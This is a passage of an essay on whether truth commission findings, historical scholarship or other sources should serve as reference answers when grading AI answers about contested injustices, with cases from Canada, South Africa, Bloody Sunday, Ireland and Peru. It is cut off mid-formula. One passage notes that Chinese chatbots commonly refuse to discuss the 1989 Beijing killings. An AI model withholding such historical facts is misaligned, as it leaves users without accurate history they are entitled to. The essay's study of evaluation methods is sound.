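# Judging AI answers about historical injustice against truth commission reports

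## Truth commissions, official inquiries and reference answers

A truth commission is a temporary official body that investigates a pattern of past abuse, hears from the people who suffered it and publishes a report. Most have followed a civil war, a dictatorship or, in South Africa, apartheid. Canada and Norway have since used them to examine how they treated Indigenous peoples and minorities in peacetime. The reports are long, official and public, which makes them an obvious reference for checking AI answers about an injustice that a country still argues over.

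To score a model's answer, a tester needs a reference answer, which is a text or list of claims to compare it with. Suppose a user asks a model whether Norway wronged the Kvens, a Finnish-descended minority in the north of the country. From the second half of the nineteenth century, the state pursued Norwegianization, the assimilation of the Sámi, Kvens and Forest Finns into Norwegian language and culture. The model replies that there was such a policy, that many families lost their language, and that people today differ on how to judge it. The score for this reply depends on the reference answer. Yilmaz and Beaupre (2025), in *References to the Words “History” (Historie) and “Historical” (Historisk)*, give in English a passage where Norway's truth commission wrote that public authorities must acknowledge injustice against all three groups. A tester who uses that passage as the reference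 answer will mark the reply down for avoiding the question, while a tester whose reference answer treats the moral side as a matter of opinion will give it full marks.

### How a commission reaches its findings

A truth commission starts from a mandate, normally an executive decree or a law passed by parliament, according to *The Legal Mandate of a Truth Commission* (2013), a guide from the International Center for Transitional Justice (ICTJ). The mandate sets the years and kinds of abuse the commission may examine and the powers of its staff. Norway's parliament asked for an investigation of Norwegianization and its consequences. The extracts in Barranger's *History References* show that Canada's commission resulted from the settlement of a class action by former pupils of the residential schools, the state-funded and mostly church-run boarding schools for Indigenous children.

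The UN's human rights office (OHCHR) believes the choice of members defines a truth commission more than anything else. In *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (2006), it advises governments to settle the mandate first, then consult widely on the members, and not to appoint party politicians.

Staff then gather archives and testimony. Access to archives depends on the state's cooperation, though governments increasingly give commissions the power to subpoena witnesses and to search for and seize documents. For testimony, a trained statement-taker usually interviews one victim or witness in private. A typical commission collects 7,000 to 20,000 statements, though Norway's commission collected just over 760 personal stories. Coders may enter the statements into a database to reveal patterns. Many commissions also hold public hearings.

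Commissions don't have time to look into every case, so they investigate some representative ones in depth and describe the rest as a pattern. OHCHR calls the result a "global truth" and warns that it often disappoints people who came forward hoping to have their own case solved. There may also be no finding on a particular school or killing, which is a problem for a tester who wants to score an answer about it. A finding is a conclusion that an inquiry states as its own, as distinct from testimony it records or measures it recommends.

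The Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *TRC Final Report* gives an unusually frank account of how South Africa's commissioners got from statements to findings. A committee considered each statement together with whatever investigators and researchers had found. It could reject the statement as untrue or outside the mandate, send it back for more corroboration, or accept it as true on a balance of probability, meaning more likely than not. Where nothing corroborated a story, the commission mostly declared itself “unable to make a finding”. That happened often in KwaZulu-Natal, a province where hospitals and police stations told investigators they no longer had files more than five years old. An “unable” finding from there is evidence of missing records rather than evidence against the event, so a model that affirmed the event would not be contradicting the commission.

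The Truth and Reconciliation Commission also changed its definitions. At first it did not count arson and displacement as “severe ill-treatment”, one of the categories in the law that created it. Violence in KwaZulu-Natal led the commissioners to change that policy and review the claims they had rejected, although the stories in those claims were the same.

The process ends with the report and the state's response to it. President Mandela received the South African report in October 1998, but disputes and legal action delayed the final amended version until March 2003, as Pisani and Kim recount in *Historians and the South African Truth & Reconciliation Commission*. Recommendations are seldom binding. In 2006, OHCHR could name only El Salvador and Sierra Leone as countries that had given a commission the power to make mandatory recommendations. A commission dissolves once it has reported,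 so no one has the authority to correct the text when new evidence appears.

### Courts, judicial inquiries and historians

Truth commissions cannot convict or punish anyone, and they require less proof than criminal courts, which must establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt. When people complained that its evidence was untested, the South African Truth and Reconciliation Commission replied that it was “not a court of law”. It worked on the balance of probabilities, deliberately gave victims the benefit of the doubt, and called its conclusions findings to distinguish them from verdicts. Other commissions have set different standards, and they generally require more proof to name a perpetrator than to describe a pattern. Statements in the same report may therefore rest on different amounts of proof.

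A judge chairs a judicial inquiry, which makes it look more like a court than it is. Under the UK's *Inquiries Act 2005* (2005), an inquiry panel cannot determine anyone's civil or criminal liability, and the government wrote in the official notes to the Act that findings “cannot and do not have legal effect”. The Act does not set a standard of proof. Lady Smith (2018), in *Decision by The Rt Hon Lady Smith, Chair Re: Standard of proof*, chose the balance of probabilities for Scotland's inquiry into child abuse because nobody before her faced conviction or the loss of liberty. She rejected a sliding scale as unfair but kept the right to comment on what may have happened. In the earlier inquiry into Bloody Sunday, when British soldiers shot civilians in Northern Ireland in 1972, Lord Saville declined to use the criminal standard that the soldiers argued for, according to JURIST's *UK ‘Bloody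 Sunday’ inquiry concludes casualties were unjustified* (2010).

Truth commissions and judge-led inquiries differ less in their standard of proof than in how rigorously they test evidence. According to the Institute for Government, statutory inquiries, unlike non-statutory ones, can compel witnesses and put them on oath. Some truth commissions also have strong powers, but they use testimony differently. In a dissent published with the report of South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission, commissioner Wynand Malan objected that the commission had never tested most of what victims told it and had never intended to.

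LCCSA's *Secretary of State for Education & Skills v Angella Mairs* (2005), a case note from a solicitors' association, concerns a tribunal that had to decide whether someone was fit to work with children. The English High Court held that the tribunal could depart from the factual conclusions of a statutory public inquiry if it showed a justifiable basis for its own view. A tester could reasonably treat a finding the same way, as weighty but open to rebuttal.

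Truth commissions do some of the same work as academic historians, but under worse conditions. Historians have no subpoena power, mandate, closing date or agreed standard of proof, and they rely on other historians to find their mistakes, which can take decades. Gready, who analyses truth commission reports as a genre, describes them as an imperfectly realised hybrid of the state inquiry, the human rights report and official history. This is a problem for anyone who wants to take single sentences out of a report, because a sentence may come from any of the three.

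### Four kinds of truth

Debate about whose truth to seek led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission to distinguish four notions of truth: factual or forensic, personal or narrative, social or “dialogue”, and healing or restorative.

Factual truth, the familiar kind, covers what happened to whom, where, when and how. Anyone with access can check it against documents, physical evidence and witnesses. The commissioners also counted the causes and patterns of abuse as factual truth, but conceded that for those they had to interpret and draw inferences, as social scientists do. Patterns can still be checked by counting cases, though this takes more work, while claims about causes can be checked only up to a point.

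Personal truth is what victims and perpetrators conveyed when they told their stories as they saw them. A tester can confirm that a witness said what the transcript records and can check the dates and places she mentioned, but no archive can show whether the experience meant what she said it meant. Social truth is even harder to put in an answer key. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission took the idea from the judge Albie Sachs, who contrasted “microscope truth”, which one can document and prove, with the truth of experience that people establish through discussion and debate. A tester can check who was heard and whether the hearings were public, but the discussion need not produce a claim that evidence could confirm.

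Healing truth concerns acknowledgement. The Truth and Reconciliation Commission observed that the people affected often already know the basic facts but lack a public, national record of them. It is easy enough to verify whether a state has acknowledged something, but a reference answer cannot settle whether the acknowledgement restored anyone's dignity.

Malan thought this a good exposition but complained that his colleagues had not stuck to it. When they made findings, he wrote, “all is accepted as evidence”, and extracts from testimony appeared in the chapters about what actually happened. If he was right, a tester cannot assume that a sentence states factual truth just because it appears in one of those chapters. The commissioners also quoted the writer Michael Ignatieff's more modest view that a commission can only “reduce the number of lies that can be circulated unchallenged”. On that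 view, a report is more useful for ruling out some wrong answers than for identifying the one right answer.

### Six types of statement

A tester usually scores individual claims, and claims differ in what would settle them. It helps to sort them by statement type.

| Statement type | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | State security forces tortured detainees under apartheid. | Documents, witnesses, physical evidence |
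| Estimate | Thousands of children died at Canada's residential schools. | Records, plus a stated method of counting |
| Cause | Racism drove the abuses of the apartheid years. | Argument from evidence, which may stay open |
| Moral judgement | Norway wronged the Kvens. | The facts, plus a moral standard |
| Legal label | Canada's treatment of Indigenous children was genocide. | A legal definition, and a view on who may apply it |
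| Name of a group | These people are Kvens, not Norwegian Finns. | Usage, and what members of the group prefer |

An estimate can change without anyone having made a mistake. Canada's commissioners set up a register of pupils who died at the schools, the first proper attempt in the country's history to record the number, and further research can raise the total. Causes are harder to settle, because people can agree on every event in a report and still disagree about what drove them. Malan did not deny that racism played a role in South Africa's conflict, but he objected that the commission had acknowledged nationalism, the Cold War and the fear of communism, and had then found that racism was the motivating force. He called this a contradiction in terms.

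The user's question about the Kvens calls for a moral judgement, but any decent reply will also name the group, describe events and probably give a cause. A single mark for the whole reply doesn't show which of these parts the model got wrong.

### From reference answer to score

*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard procedure. The tester gives a question, a reference answer and the tested model's answer to a model judge, which is an AI model that scores other models' answers. The judge returns a verdict, typically “correct” or “incorrect”, and the tested model's score is its share of correct verdicts. Some testers prefer a scale. In sample instructions from *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), the judge receives a reference “known to be correct” and rates the answer from 1 to 5 purely for consistency with it, and neither this procedure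 nor the standard one tests the reference itself.

Having a reference answer still makes a large difference. Han, Zhou and Yuan (2026), in *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering*, had Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 grade 4,530 answers to numerical questions about solar cells. Its verdicts were right 99.4% of the time with the reference and 84.9% without it. The lower figure overstates the judge's ability, since only about a fifth of the answers were correct and a judge that rejected everything would have been right almost 80% of the time. But Han and colleagues could compute their reference answers from 45,441 records of experimental devices, which is not possible for a question such as whether Norway wronged the Kvens.

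*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) reports that judges who have only a reference answer to rely on give low scores to correct answers that the reference omits, and that averaging several judges does not help because they share the error. If a commission's report were the reference, a model would lose points for mentioning a true event that the report did not cover.

Judges can also fail in the opposite direction, by ignoring the reference. Lee and colleagues replaced correct references with wrong ones and asked thirteen judges to grade against them. The accuracy of GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, fell by as much as 49 percentage points, while that of its successor, GPT-5, fell by less than 3. The weaker judges relied on what they had learned in training. Where a commission has overturned what most textbooks used to say, such a judge may well grade answers by the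 textbook account instead of the commission's.

Testers often call the reference answer “ground truth”. They mean that they have decided to treat it as correct for scoring, and the term adds no evidence that it is. *Synthetic Data and the Shifting Ground of Truth* (2025) describes a strictly operational use of the term, in which ground truth is whatever the people labelling the data put down. *Position* (2026), a paper from a leading machine-learning conference, argues that every ground truth is a construction and that its makers ought to state the choices behind it. Even someone who believes in plain historical facts can accept this point about commission reports. A finding that something was more likely than not becomes simply “true” in the answer key, and the definition of abuse behind the finding is left out.

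The correct answer can also depend on place, date and definition, as Feng (2026) argues in *GT-FENG*. Feng tested nine models on Medicaid, the American health programme whose rules differ between states. Between 33% and 59% of the wrong answers matched only the rules of some other state, and the share depended on how many rules Feng included for comparison. Some questions may have no single correct label. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025) covers cases where human raters disagree on principle, and reports that existing ways of checking judges can lead a tester to choose a judge that performs as much as 34% worse than the alternatives. Moral judgements and names of groups seem especially likely to cause that kind of disagreement.

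### What “contested” can mean

People who call a piece of history nationally contested can mean different kinds of dispute. One is over whether the events happened. Ignatieff's example was Argentina, where the commission's work made it impossible to keep claiming that the military had not thrown half-dead victims into the sea from helicopters. People may also accept the events but dispute their scale, such as the number of deaths, or agree on both and disagree about blame, as Malan did with his colleagues. They may also disagree about wording. McMaster University's (2021) notes on the South African report mention its discussion of what to call various groups and the commissioners' admission that not everyone agreed on the terms.

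In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) built a test of AI models from 500 “contested” events. They mostly use the word to mean that a government or an ideological movement promotes a distorted version against mainstream scholarship. They gave each event a factual and a revisionist reference narrative, but declined to treat the pair as definitive ground truth. An event that is contested in this sense can still have a good answer, because a loud dispute is not always a sign of doubt. It is much less clear that a dispute over blame or over what to call an event has one.

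There are four main views about where the reference answer should come from. One is that a truth commission's findings should be the standard, because an official body gathered the evidence, heard the people affected and reached a conclusion. Another is that historical scholarship is a better source, because historians keep correcting their accounts after a commission has closed. A third is that the model should describe the dispute and attribute each claim to those who hold it, without deciding who is right. The fourth is that the communities that suffered the injustice should decide.

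## The case for using commission findings as the standard

Missionaries, teachers, administrators and Indian agents (the officials who ran reserves) wrote most of the archived documents about Canada's residential schools. A member of Canada's advisory committee on missing children points out in The Conversation (2024) that these archives leave out the people who lived through the schools. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission could help fill this gap because it had the means to find former pupils and ask them about the schools. The national centre that keeps the commission's archive has since obtained records that churches and governments had never disclosed.

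Some of the evidence may not last. Olaniyan (2025) reports in *What's Canada Doing about Residential School Denialism* that testimony from the separate compensation process for former pupils is at risk of being destroyed, and that the witnesses are getting old. A historian who starts work in twenty years will depend heavily on what the commission collected. Public hearings also give churches, officials and former staff a chance to object while the witnesses can still answer.

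The other big argument for commissions is that a state has little motive to admit falsely to wronging children. Courts often give extra weight to a statement that damages the person who makes it, because people seldom invent such things. However, the class action settlement legally obliged Canada's government to set up its commission, as Olaniyan notes. Prime Minister Stephen Harper apologised in 2008, and his successor, Justin Trudeau, accepted the final report in 2015. The acceptance matters because a commission's finding is not an admission by the government until the government accepts it.

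### Ignatieff and the lies that circulate

Michael Ignatieff, the Canadian writer whom South Africa's commissioners quoted, defends truth commissions, though he concedes on his website that the South African one did not necessarily give black and white South Africans a shared truth. He thinks it did drive two lies out of public life: that apartheid had not really been so bad, and that if it had, a few bad apples were to blame. In his view, enough particular cases, such as a boy whose head was smashed against a radiator and an activist who was burned to death, made it clear that “the whole barrel was rotten”.

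His concern is political, because unchallenged lies could have let white South Africans look back on apartheid with what he calls a morally blind nostalgia. He argued at a Harvard forum that “impermissible lies” prevent societies from healing after extreme conflict, according to the Belfer Center's *The Truth about Truth Commissions*. He hoped Canada's commission would achieve what South Africa's had.

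The difference between the two lies matters for scoring. “A few bad apples” is a factual claim about a pattern, and many cases from different places and years can refute it. “Apartheid was not really so bad” is a moral judgement, so the cases don't strictly disprove it, though they make it very hard to hold sincerely.

It is less clear whether the Canadian commission had the effect Ignatieff hoped for. Matt James, a political scientist who contributed research to it, told Olaniyan that putting some basic facts on the record had made the most outrageous denials “just untenable”. But after the Tk̓emlúps te Secwépemc First Nation announced suspected graves at the former Kamloops school in 2021, people turned up at night with shovels to see for themselves. Ignatieff promised only that lies would not circulate unchallenged, so they could still spread widely. Even that promise may not hold with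 a chatbot. Other people can object to a lie in a newspaper or a parliament, but a chatbot user is usually alone with the answer, so any challenge has to be in the answer itself.

### A floor or a script

A commission's findings could serve as a minimum standard, meaning an answer may not contradict them, or as a stricter one that requires an answer to reproduce them in full.

Suppose a user asks what Canada's residential schools were. Canada's Truth and Reconciliation Commission established that thousands of children died at them and described the system as cultural genocide. A reply that puts the deaths at a handful fails whether the findings are used as a minimum standard of accuracy or as a script to follow. Another reply describes the removal of children from their families, the abuse and the deaths, adds that some former pupils remember kind teachers, and never uses the phrase “cultural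 genocide”. It meets the minimum standard but loses marks if the findings are used as a script.

A test that only checks whether an answer contradicts the commission's report can miss sanitization, which means mentioning an event while leaving out its central harm. For example, an answer would pass if it described residential schools only as boarding schools where Indigenous children learned English and a trade. A tester can fix this by listing a few findings that every general answer must include. The list has to depend on the question, since someone who asks when the last school closed mainly needs a date.

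Ignatieff's argument supports the floor and perhaps the patch, but not the script, because many different accounts can be true even after lies are ruled out. A script also limits answers to what the commission had a mandate to investigate. Historians have gone on to study Canada's day schools, for instance, but a script about residential schools would give a model no credit for including them. The floor penalises a true answer wherever the commission's finding is wrong, so a tester should let good new evidence override a finding.

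### Denialism and honest doubt

Canadian scholars of residential school denialism tend to want more than a minimum standard. Justice and Carleton, who teach Indigenous studies and history, define denialism as rejecting or misrepresenting basic facts about the schools to undermine truth and reconciliation. They stress that denialists rarely claim the schools never existed.

Some of the eight common denialist moves that Justice and Carleton list rest on claims that anyone can check. The excuse that the schools were "of the times", for example, implies that nobody objected then, but Indigenous parents, church employees and the medical expert of the Department of Indian Affairs all did. Other moves are about emphasis, such as the false balance of presenting the good and the bad as equal halves of the story, which a speaker can do without saying anything false. The list also includes denying that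 Canada committed genocide, which is a dispute over a label. Justice and Carleton regard it as incorrect to say that cultural genocide is not genocide. A model that repeated the commission's phrase "cultural genocide" and then distinguished it from genocide proper might therefore satisfy a script written from the report and still count as denialist on their list.

Their definition also includes a motive, which a tester can't determine from a chatbot's answer, so only the part about misrepresenting basic facts is usable for scoring.

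One argument for a fixed standard is that without one, denialists will never stop demanding proof. In The Conversation, the committee member describes denialists who want communities to exhume bodies, and doubts that they would accept the result. She distinguishes them from people who know little about the schools and can pick up denialist material without realising it. These people are presumably the most likely to ask a chatbot. Ry Moran, the archivist who directed statement gathering for the commission and founded the national centre, told Olaniyan that denialism dehumanises survivors and endangers the rule of law.

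In *Role and Responsibility of Historians in Fighting Denialism*, Carleton acknowledges that the consensus among historians on the harm done by the schools is not unanimous. He thinks the handful of dissenters, some of whom have no expertise on the subject, lend denialism undeserved legitimacy. He may well be right about them, but a tester has to show this from the evidence for each claim, because "denialist" describes a person's conduct and doesn't refute their claims.

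One critic, a pseudonymous blogger at Dead Wild Roses who claims no expertise in the subject, accepts that the schools involved forced removal, abuse, neglect and deaths. But the blogger asks what a ban on denialism would punish, and whether it would cover someone who asks if a radar anomaly is a confirmed grave or who disputes the word "genocide". "These are not all the same act, morally or historically", the blogger argues. The worry about "genocide" is well founded, since Justice and Carleton include that dispute on their list.

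In the comments under the post, a reader insisted that there was zero evidence of cultural assimilation. The blogger, though a critic of the word "denialism", responded by citing the 1920 amendment that made attendance compulsory and official statements of the policy's aim, and suggested that they go through the record claim by claim. In effect, the blogger was holding the reader to a minimum set of documented facts.

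### Attempts to write the standard into law

New Democrat MP Leah Gazan introduced *Bill C-413* (2024) in the Canadian House of Commons in September 2024. It would have made it a crime to wilfully promote hatred against Indigenous peoples “by condoning, denying, downplaying or justifying” the residential school system “or by misrepresenting facts relating to it”, with a maximum sentence of two years in prison. Prosecutors would have had to prove wilful promotion of hatred, not just a false statement. Speakers would have had a defence if they established that their statements were true, or if they reasonably believed them to be true and were discussing a matter of public interest for the public benefit. Any prosecution would have required the Attorney General's consent. In the debate published by openParliament, Gazan argued that survivors deserved to heal, and described denialism as “calling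 irrefutable historical facts into question”.

The bill died when the government prorogued Parliament in January 2025. Gazan brought the same offence back that October as *Bill C-254* (2025). Passafiume (2026) reports in *Minister won't commit to criminalizing residential school denialism* that the new bill was still before the House in September 2026.

Amending Bill C-9, the government's Combatting Hate Act, offered a faster way to create a denialism offence. The bill was already in a Senate committee when Nancy Karetak-Lindell, a senator from Nunavut who had attended a residential school, proposed the amendment. Her version of the offence, printed in the Standing Senate Committee on Human Rights' *Third Report* (2026), covered “condoning, denying or downplaying” the residential school system. It dropped “justifying” and the clause about misrepresenting facts. The committee adopted the amendment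 on June 1, 2026, by seven votes to one, with three abstentions.

Karetak-Lindell argued mainly for consistency. Canadian law already treats Holocaust denial as hate propaganda when someone uses it to promote antisemitism, and she wanted the same protection for Indigenous peoples. In the debate of June 3, printed in the Senate of Canada's *Criminal Code* (2026), she told senators that the harms of the schools “are not contested in Canadian public law or policy”. She added that the offence would not restrict historical discussion, academic inquiry or personal testimony, including testimony from survivors who believe that the schools did them good. Mary Jane McCallum, another senator who had attended a residential school, had worried about what would happen to those survivors.

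Pierre Moreau, who represents the government in the Senate, replied that nobody had consulted Indigenous peoples on the amendment or done a legal analysis of it. He supported the aim and thought the bill already offered protection against anti-Indigenous hatred. Patti LaBoucane-Benson, the only senator to vote no in committee, had done her doctoral research on the subject and feared the amendment was too weak. She argued that Indigenous leaders might prefer a heavier penalty and that no one had asked them.

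The Senate rejected the committee's report by 41 votes to 32, with two abstentions (Senate of Canada, *Vote Details*, 2026). The report contained four amendments that the Senate voted on together, so the 41 votes can't be read as a count of senators who opposed a denialism offence. The next day, the Senate passed Bill C-9 without the offence by 45 to 13 (The Catholic Register, *Religious speech protection in Bill C-9 fails to pass Senate*). First Nations leaders in British Columbia and Ontario condemned the rejection in a joint statement, and in July the Assembly of First Nations passed an emergency resolution calling for a law against residential school denialism (Passafiume, *Chiefs call on feds to criminalize residential school denialism as hate speech*, 2026).

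In *Senate rejects amendment to criminalize residential school denialism*, Carleton answered the free-speech objection by telling Bimal that the target was “very high-profile people” who make money from bad-faith arguments. Neither text mentions fame or money, so his assurance depends on the hatred requirement and on prosecutors' restraint.

The most useful committee exchange for a tester began when Senator Flordeliz Osler asked whether it was a problem that the law nowhere defined the residential school system. Marianne Breese, counsel at the Department of Justice, thought it wasn't. According to the committee's *Evidence* (2026), she expected courts to look at the body of factual evidence, including “other findings” and the reports of the special interlocutor, whom the government had appointed to examine missing children and unmarked burials. So a court would start from official findings,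 but the accused could still escape conviction by proving them wrong. The word “downplaying” goes further and would worry an honest sceptic most, since people can downplay an injustice while saying only true things. The free-speech objection is much weaker for a test of chatbots, because nobody risks prison. The vagueness is just as much of a problem, because two graders can easily disagree about whether an answer downplays something.

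### When the official finding is propaganda

The main objection to this standard is that a model bound to official findings will repeat official history. The hard case is China, whose Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023. They require providers to uphold “core socialist values” and forbid content that incites people to subvert state power. Chinese chatbots commonly refuse to discuss the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989. A tester who takes marks off for contradicting a Canadian commission is doing something that looks similar, because the tester also expects the model to agree with a state-authorized body's account of what happened.

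Some truth commissions are independent, and some of their findings go against the interest of the state. These are reasons to use commission findings as the standard, but they don't apply to every commission or finding.

Truth commissions vary in how independent they are. A writer in The New York Review of Books observed of South Africa that “all truth commissions are the product of political negotiation and compromise”. Canada's commission was fairly independent, since the survivors' lawsuit forced the state to act. Even so, independence mostly protects commissioners' conclusions on the questions they receive, and does much less about questions the mandate leaves out.

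Whether an admission goes against the interest of whoever makes it is a better test, but it requires identifying that interest. South Africa's commission reported to President Mandela, whose party, the African National Congress (ANC), had fought apartheid, so findings against the apartheid state were easy for his government to accept. Findings against the ANC were not, and the party went to court to try to stop publication. In Canada, the same state ran the schools, apologised and paid compensation. But interests can change after an apology. Dead Wild Roses points to funding, careers and institutional prestige that now depend on a particular account of the schools. That doesn't make the account false, but a claim that is easy for an institution to make today deserves less credit on this test than an admission forced by a lawsuit.

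China shows why the test has to apply to single findings and not to whole documents. In 1981 the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted a resolution on the party's history, which held that the Cultural Revolution had caused the heaviest losses since the founding of the People's Republic and that Mao Zedong had started and led it. No independent body wrote this, but the admission was damaging to the party, and a model that denied it would be wrong. The same resolution ruled that Mao's merits came first and his errors second, which suited the party. A minimum standard built only from the damaging admissions would include the findings on the Cultural Revolution and leave out the ranking of Mao's merits and errors, whereas a model required to repeat the whole resolution would have to state both.

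For democracies, the test gives no extra weight to findings that clear the state. Such findings may still be correct, but they must be judged on their evidence alone, and later inquiries have overturned some of them.

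## The case for using historical scholarship instead

The main reason to take the reference answer from historical scholarship is that historians can keep correcting their own and each other's accounts long after a truth commission has closed. On this view, a commission's report is one source among several. The tester reads it alongside later research and updates the reference answer when the research changes.

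The case for scholarship does not depend on historians being a different kind of investigator. Maier (2000), in *Doing history, doing justice*, examined war-crimes trials after the Second World War and the cases of Chile, Argentina, reunified Germany and South Africa, focusing on what historians' work has in common with that of commissioners and courts. All of them establish, explain and interpret a narrative of political violence. If their work is that similar, the advantage of scholarship has to come mostly from what happens after publication. Du Pisani and Kim say that historians are committed to a debate that never ends.

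### Historians on the South African report

Deborah Posel, a South African academic who later co-edited a book of essays on her country's truth commission, gave a paper on its report at a Johannesburg workshop in June 1999 (Posel, *The TRC Report*). According to the Helen Suzman Foundation's *Historians, history and the South African TRC*, she thought the commissioners failed to “grapple with the complexities of social causation”. In her view, they described prominent cases with too little context to show how things changed over time, and they didn't engage with existing historical work on apartheid. Two other contributors to the book, Philip Bonner and Noor Nieftagodien, examined the report's chapter on violence in Kathorus, east of Johannesburg. They argued that the commission hadn't tried to establish the several causes of the violence, let alone weigh them.

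These complaints are about causes, and historians agree that the commission uncovered a great deal about events, including where many victims were buried and the existence of a secret chemical and biological weapons programme. The report may therefore be the best source for questions about who killed whom, but a tester would do better to use the historians' work for questions about why.

The report also has little on the forced removal of millions of people in the 1960s and 1970s, or on abuses by South Africans in Namibia, which South Africa then ruled. A tester would need other sources for both.

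Charles Villa-Vicencio, who ran the commission's research department, accepted many of the criticisms. He said his staff had compiled the report in great haste, and he thought of it as a "road map" that would open a debate. A tester who treats the report as final gives it more authority than he did.

But historians were slow to take up the invitation. Only one of them, Russell Ally, had played a leading role in the commission, and four years after the report few had published any criticism of it. The Helen Suzman Foundation's article attributes this partly to how few historians were researching the recent political past. Scholarship can correct its errors on a subject only if people are researching it.

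### Opposition to an official truth

Some historians object on principle to any authority deciding what happened in the past. According to Free Speech Debate, such historians in France formed Liberté pour l'Histoire in 2005 and campaigned against memory laws, which ban the denial of certain crimes or declare officially what those crimes were. In his 2008 appeal, *Appel de Blois*, the group's chairman, Pierre Nora, accepted that governments look after a country's collective memory but asked them not to establish “an official truth” by law.

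In *The freedom of historical debate is under attack by the memory police*, Garton Ash explained that he had signed because Switzerland prosecuted people for denying that what happened to the Armenians in the last years of the Ottoman Empire was genocide, while Turkey prosecuted people for saying that it was. A tester who took reference answers from national law would have to pass an answer in one country and fail it in the other.

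The appeal is about criminal penalties, which a test of chatbots doesn't impose, and a commission isn't a legislature. But the worry about freezing an answer that research may still change also applies to such a test, and it is much stronger for some questions than for others. Many French historians hesitated to join the group because its principles also called into question the law against Holocaust denial. No serious research is going to reopen whether the Holocaust happened, so a tester loses nothing by fixing that answer. Fixing the number of people who died in a poorly documented war is riskier, because research may still change it.

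### Bloody Sunday, investigated twice

On 30 January 1972 British soldiers opened fire during a banned civil rights march in Londonderry and killed thirteen civilians. A fourteenth died later. Lord Widgery, the Lord Chief Justice of England, agreed the next day to hold an inquiry.

In *Report of the Tribunal appointed to inquire into the events on Sunday*, Widgery (1972) called his inquiry a fact-finding exercise and kept it narrow so that he could finish quickly. He covered only the streets where the disturbances and shooting took place, from the first violence on the march to the end of the affair. He heard 114 witnesses in 17 sessions, but did not think it necessary to hear the wounded who were still in hospital. The march's organisers had collected many statements from residents, but these reached him late and he used only what he considered new in them.

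Widgery published his report in April, eleven weeks after the shootings. His first conclusion, reproduced in Alpha History's *The Widgery Report into 'Bloody Sunday' (1972)*, was that nobody would have died if the march's organisers had not created a highly dangerous situation. He saw no reason to suppose that the soldiers would have fired if nobody had fired at them first. According to The Independent, he claimed that many of the dead had been armed, and his harshest remark about the soldiers was that their actions "bordered on the reckless".

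Lord Saville's inquiry, which the British government announced in 1998, took twelve years. In *Principal Conclusions and Overall Assessment of the Bloody Sunday Inquiry*, Saville, Hoyt and Toohey (2010) thought it “artificial in the extreme” to leave out the injured, and impossible to explain the day without examining what led up to it. They found that none of the people shot by the company responsible had a firearm and that only one, Gerald Donaghey, probably had a bomb. None of them posed a threat, and the soldiers gave no warning, according to the extracts in the BBC's *Key findings*. The paratroopers had fired first, and a number of soldiers had “knowingly put forward false accounts” (Highland Radio, *Some key findings of Lord Saville’s inquiry were*, 2010). Prime Minister David Cameron told the House of Commons that the shootings were “both unjustified and unjustifiable”, according to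 The Atlantic Philanthropies. Saville and his colleagues did agree with Widgery that it had been reasonable to stop the march with barriers.

Some of the evidence that discredited Widgery dated from the night of the shootings, when military police took statements from the soldiers. Widgery mentioned these statements in his report, but the families' lawyers did not have them. Dermot Walsh, a law professor at the University of Limerick, compared them with what the same soldiers later told the tribunal and found that the accounts had changed considerably. In his view, the changes made shootings that had originally sounded unlawful or reckless look more defensible (The Irish Times, *Cumulative effect of Government document destroys the credibility of Widgery Report*). The Irish Government, in *Bloody Sunday and the Report of the Widgery Tribunal*, added that Widgery's conclusions did not match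 the body of his own report, which a careful reader could have spotted in 1972.

The British government based its position on Widgery's findings for more than two decades. A tester who had used them as ground truth in those years would have marked a model wrong for saying that the victims were unarmed.

This case is fairly favourable to scholarship, since Walsh, an academic, found the discrepancy years before Saville reported. But he had only documents, and it took a second official inquiry, with the power to question the soldiers, to conclude that some of them had lied. Someone following the scholarship in 2000 would have had good reason to reject Widgery's findings, but less evidence for deciding what should replace them.

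### Testimony in Ireland

Ireland's Commission of Investigation into Mother and Baby Homes began with the work of Catherine Corless, an amateur historian of Tuam in County Galway. She obtained death records for 796 children from a home there for unmarried mothers and their babies. The outcry led the government to set up the commission in 2015. It reported in January 2021 that about 9,000 children had died in the 18 institutions it investigated.

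Survivors mostly accepted the commission's findings on deaths but disputed what it had done with their testimony. About 550 people had spoken to a confidential committee. In the main report, the commissioners concluded that there was no evidence that church or state authorities had forced women into the homes, and very little evidence of forced adoption. Many survivors had told them the opposite. In June 2021 Mary Daly, a historian who had sat on the commission, told an academic seminar that witnesses had not given this testimony on oath, that nobody had tested it, and that checking it and working it into the main report would have taken a lot more time.

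Malan complained that South Africa's commissioners accepted untested testimony as evidence. The Irish commissioners went to the other extreme, and their phrase "no evidence" is misleading unless the reader knows what testimony they set aside. A reference answer that restated "no evidence" as "women were not forced" would be wrong.

Two survivors, Philomena Lee and Mary Harney, took the matter to the High Court. In December 2021 the state conceded that the commission had broken its statutory duty by not showing people who were identifiable in the report the draft passages about them. The state did not accept that any finding was false, and the court did not strike the report down. The breach still matters to a tester because these witnesses never had the chance to point out mistakes in those passages.

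This case is also hard to use as an argument for leaving things to historians. The commission included a historian, and her caution about untested testimony is the kind historians learn in training.

### How many people died in Peru

Peru's truth commission investigated two decades of war between the state and the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement. The Peruvian Truth and Reconciliation Commission's *Final Report* gives 69,280 as the "most probable figure" for the dead. That was twice the previous official estimate, according to The Irish Times' *Peru report says 69,000 died rebel violence*. The commission had records of only about 24,000 victims, and its statisticians used multiple systems estimation to infer the rest.

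The method uses the overlap between separate lists of victims. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group (HRDAG), a non-profit organisation that worked on the Peruvian figures, gives a small example in HRDAG's *Multiple Systems Estimation*. One list has 10 names, another has 8, and 2 names are on both. So the first list caught 2 of the 8 people on the second, which is a quarter. If it caught a quarter of all the victims as well, its 10 names are a quarter of the total, and there were 40 victims. In general,

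N = A × B / M

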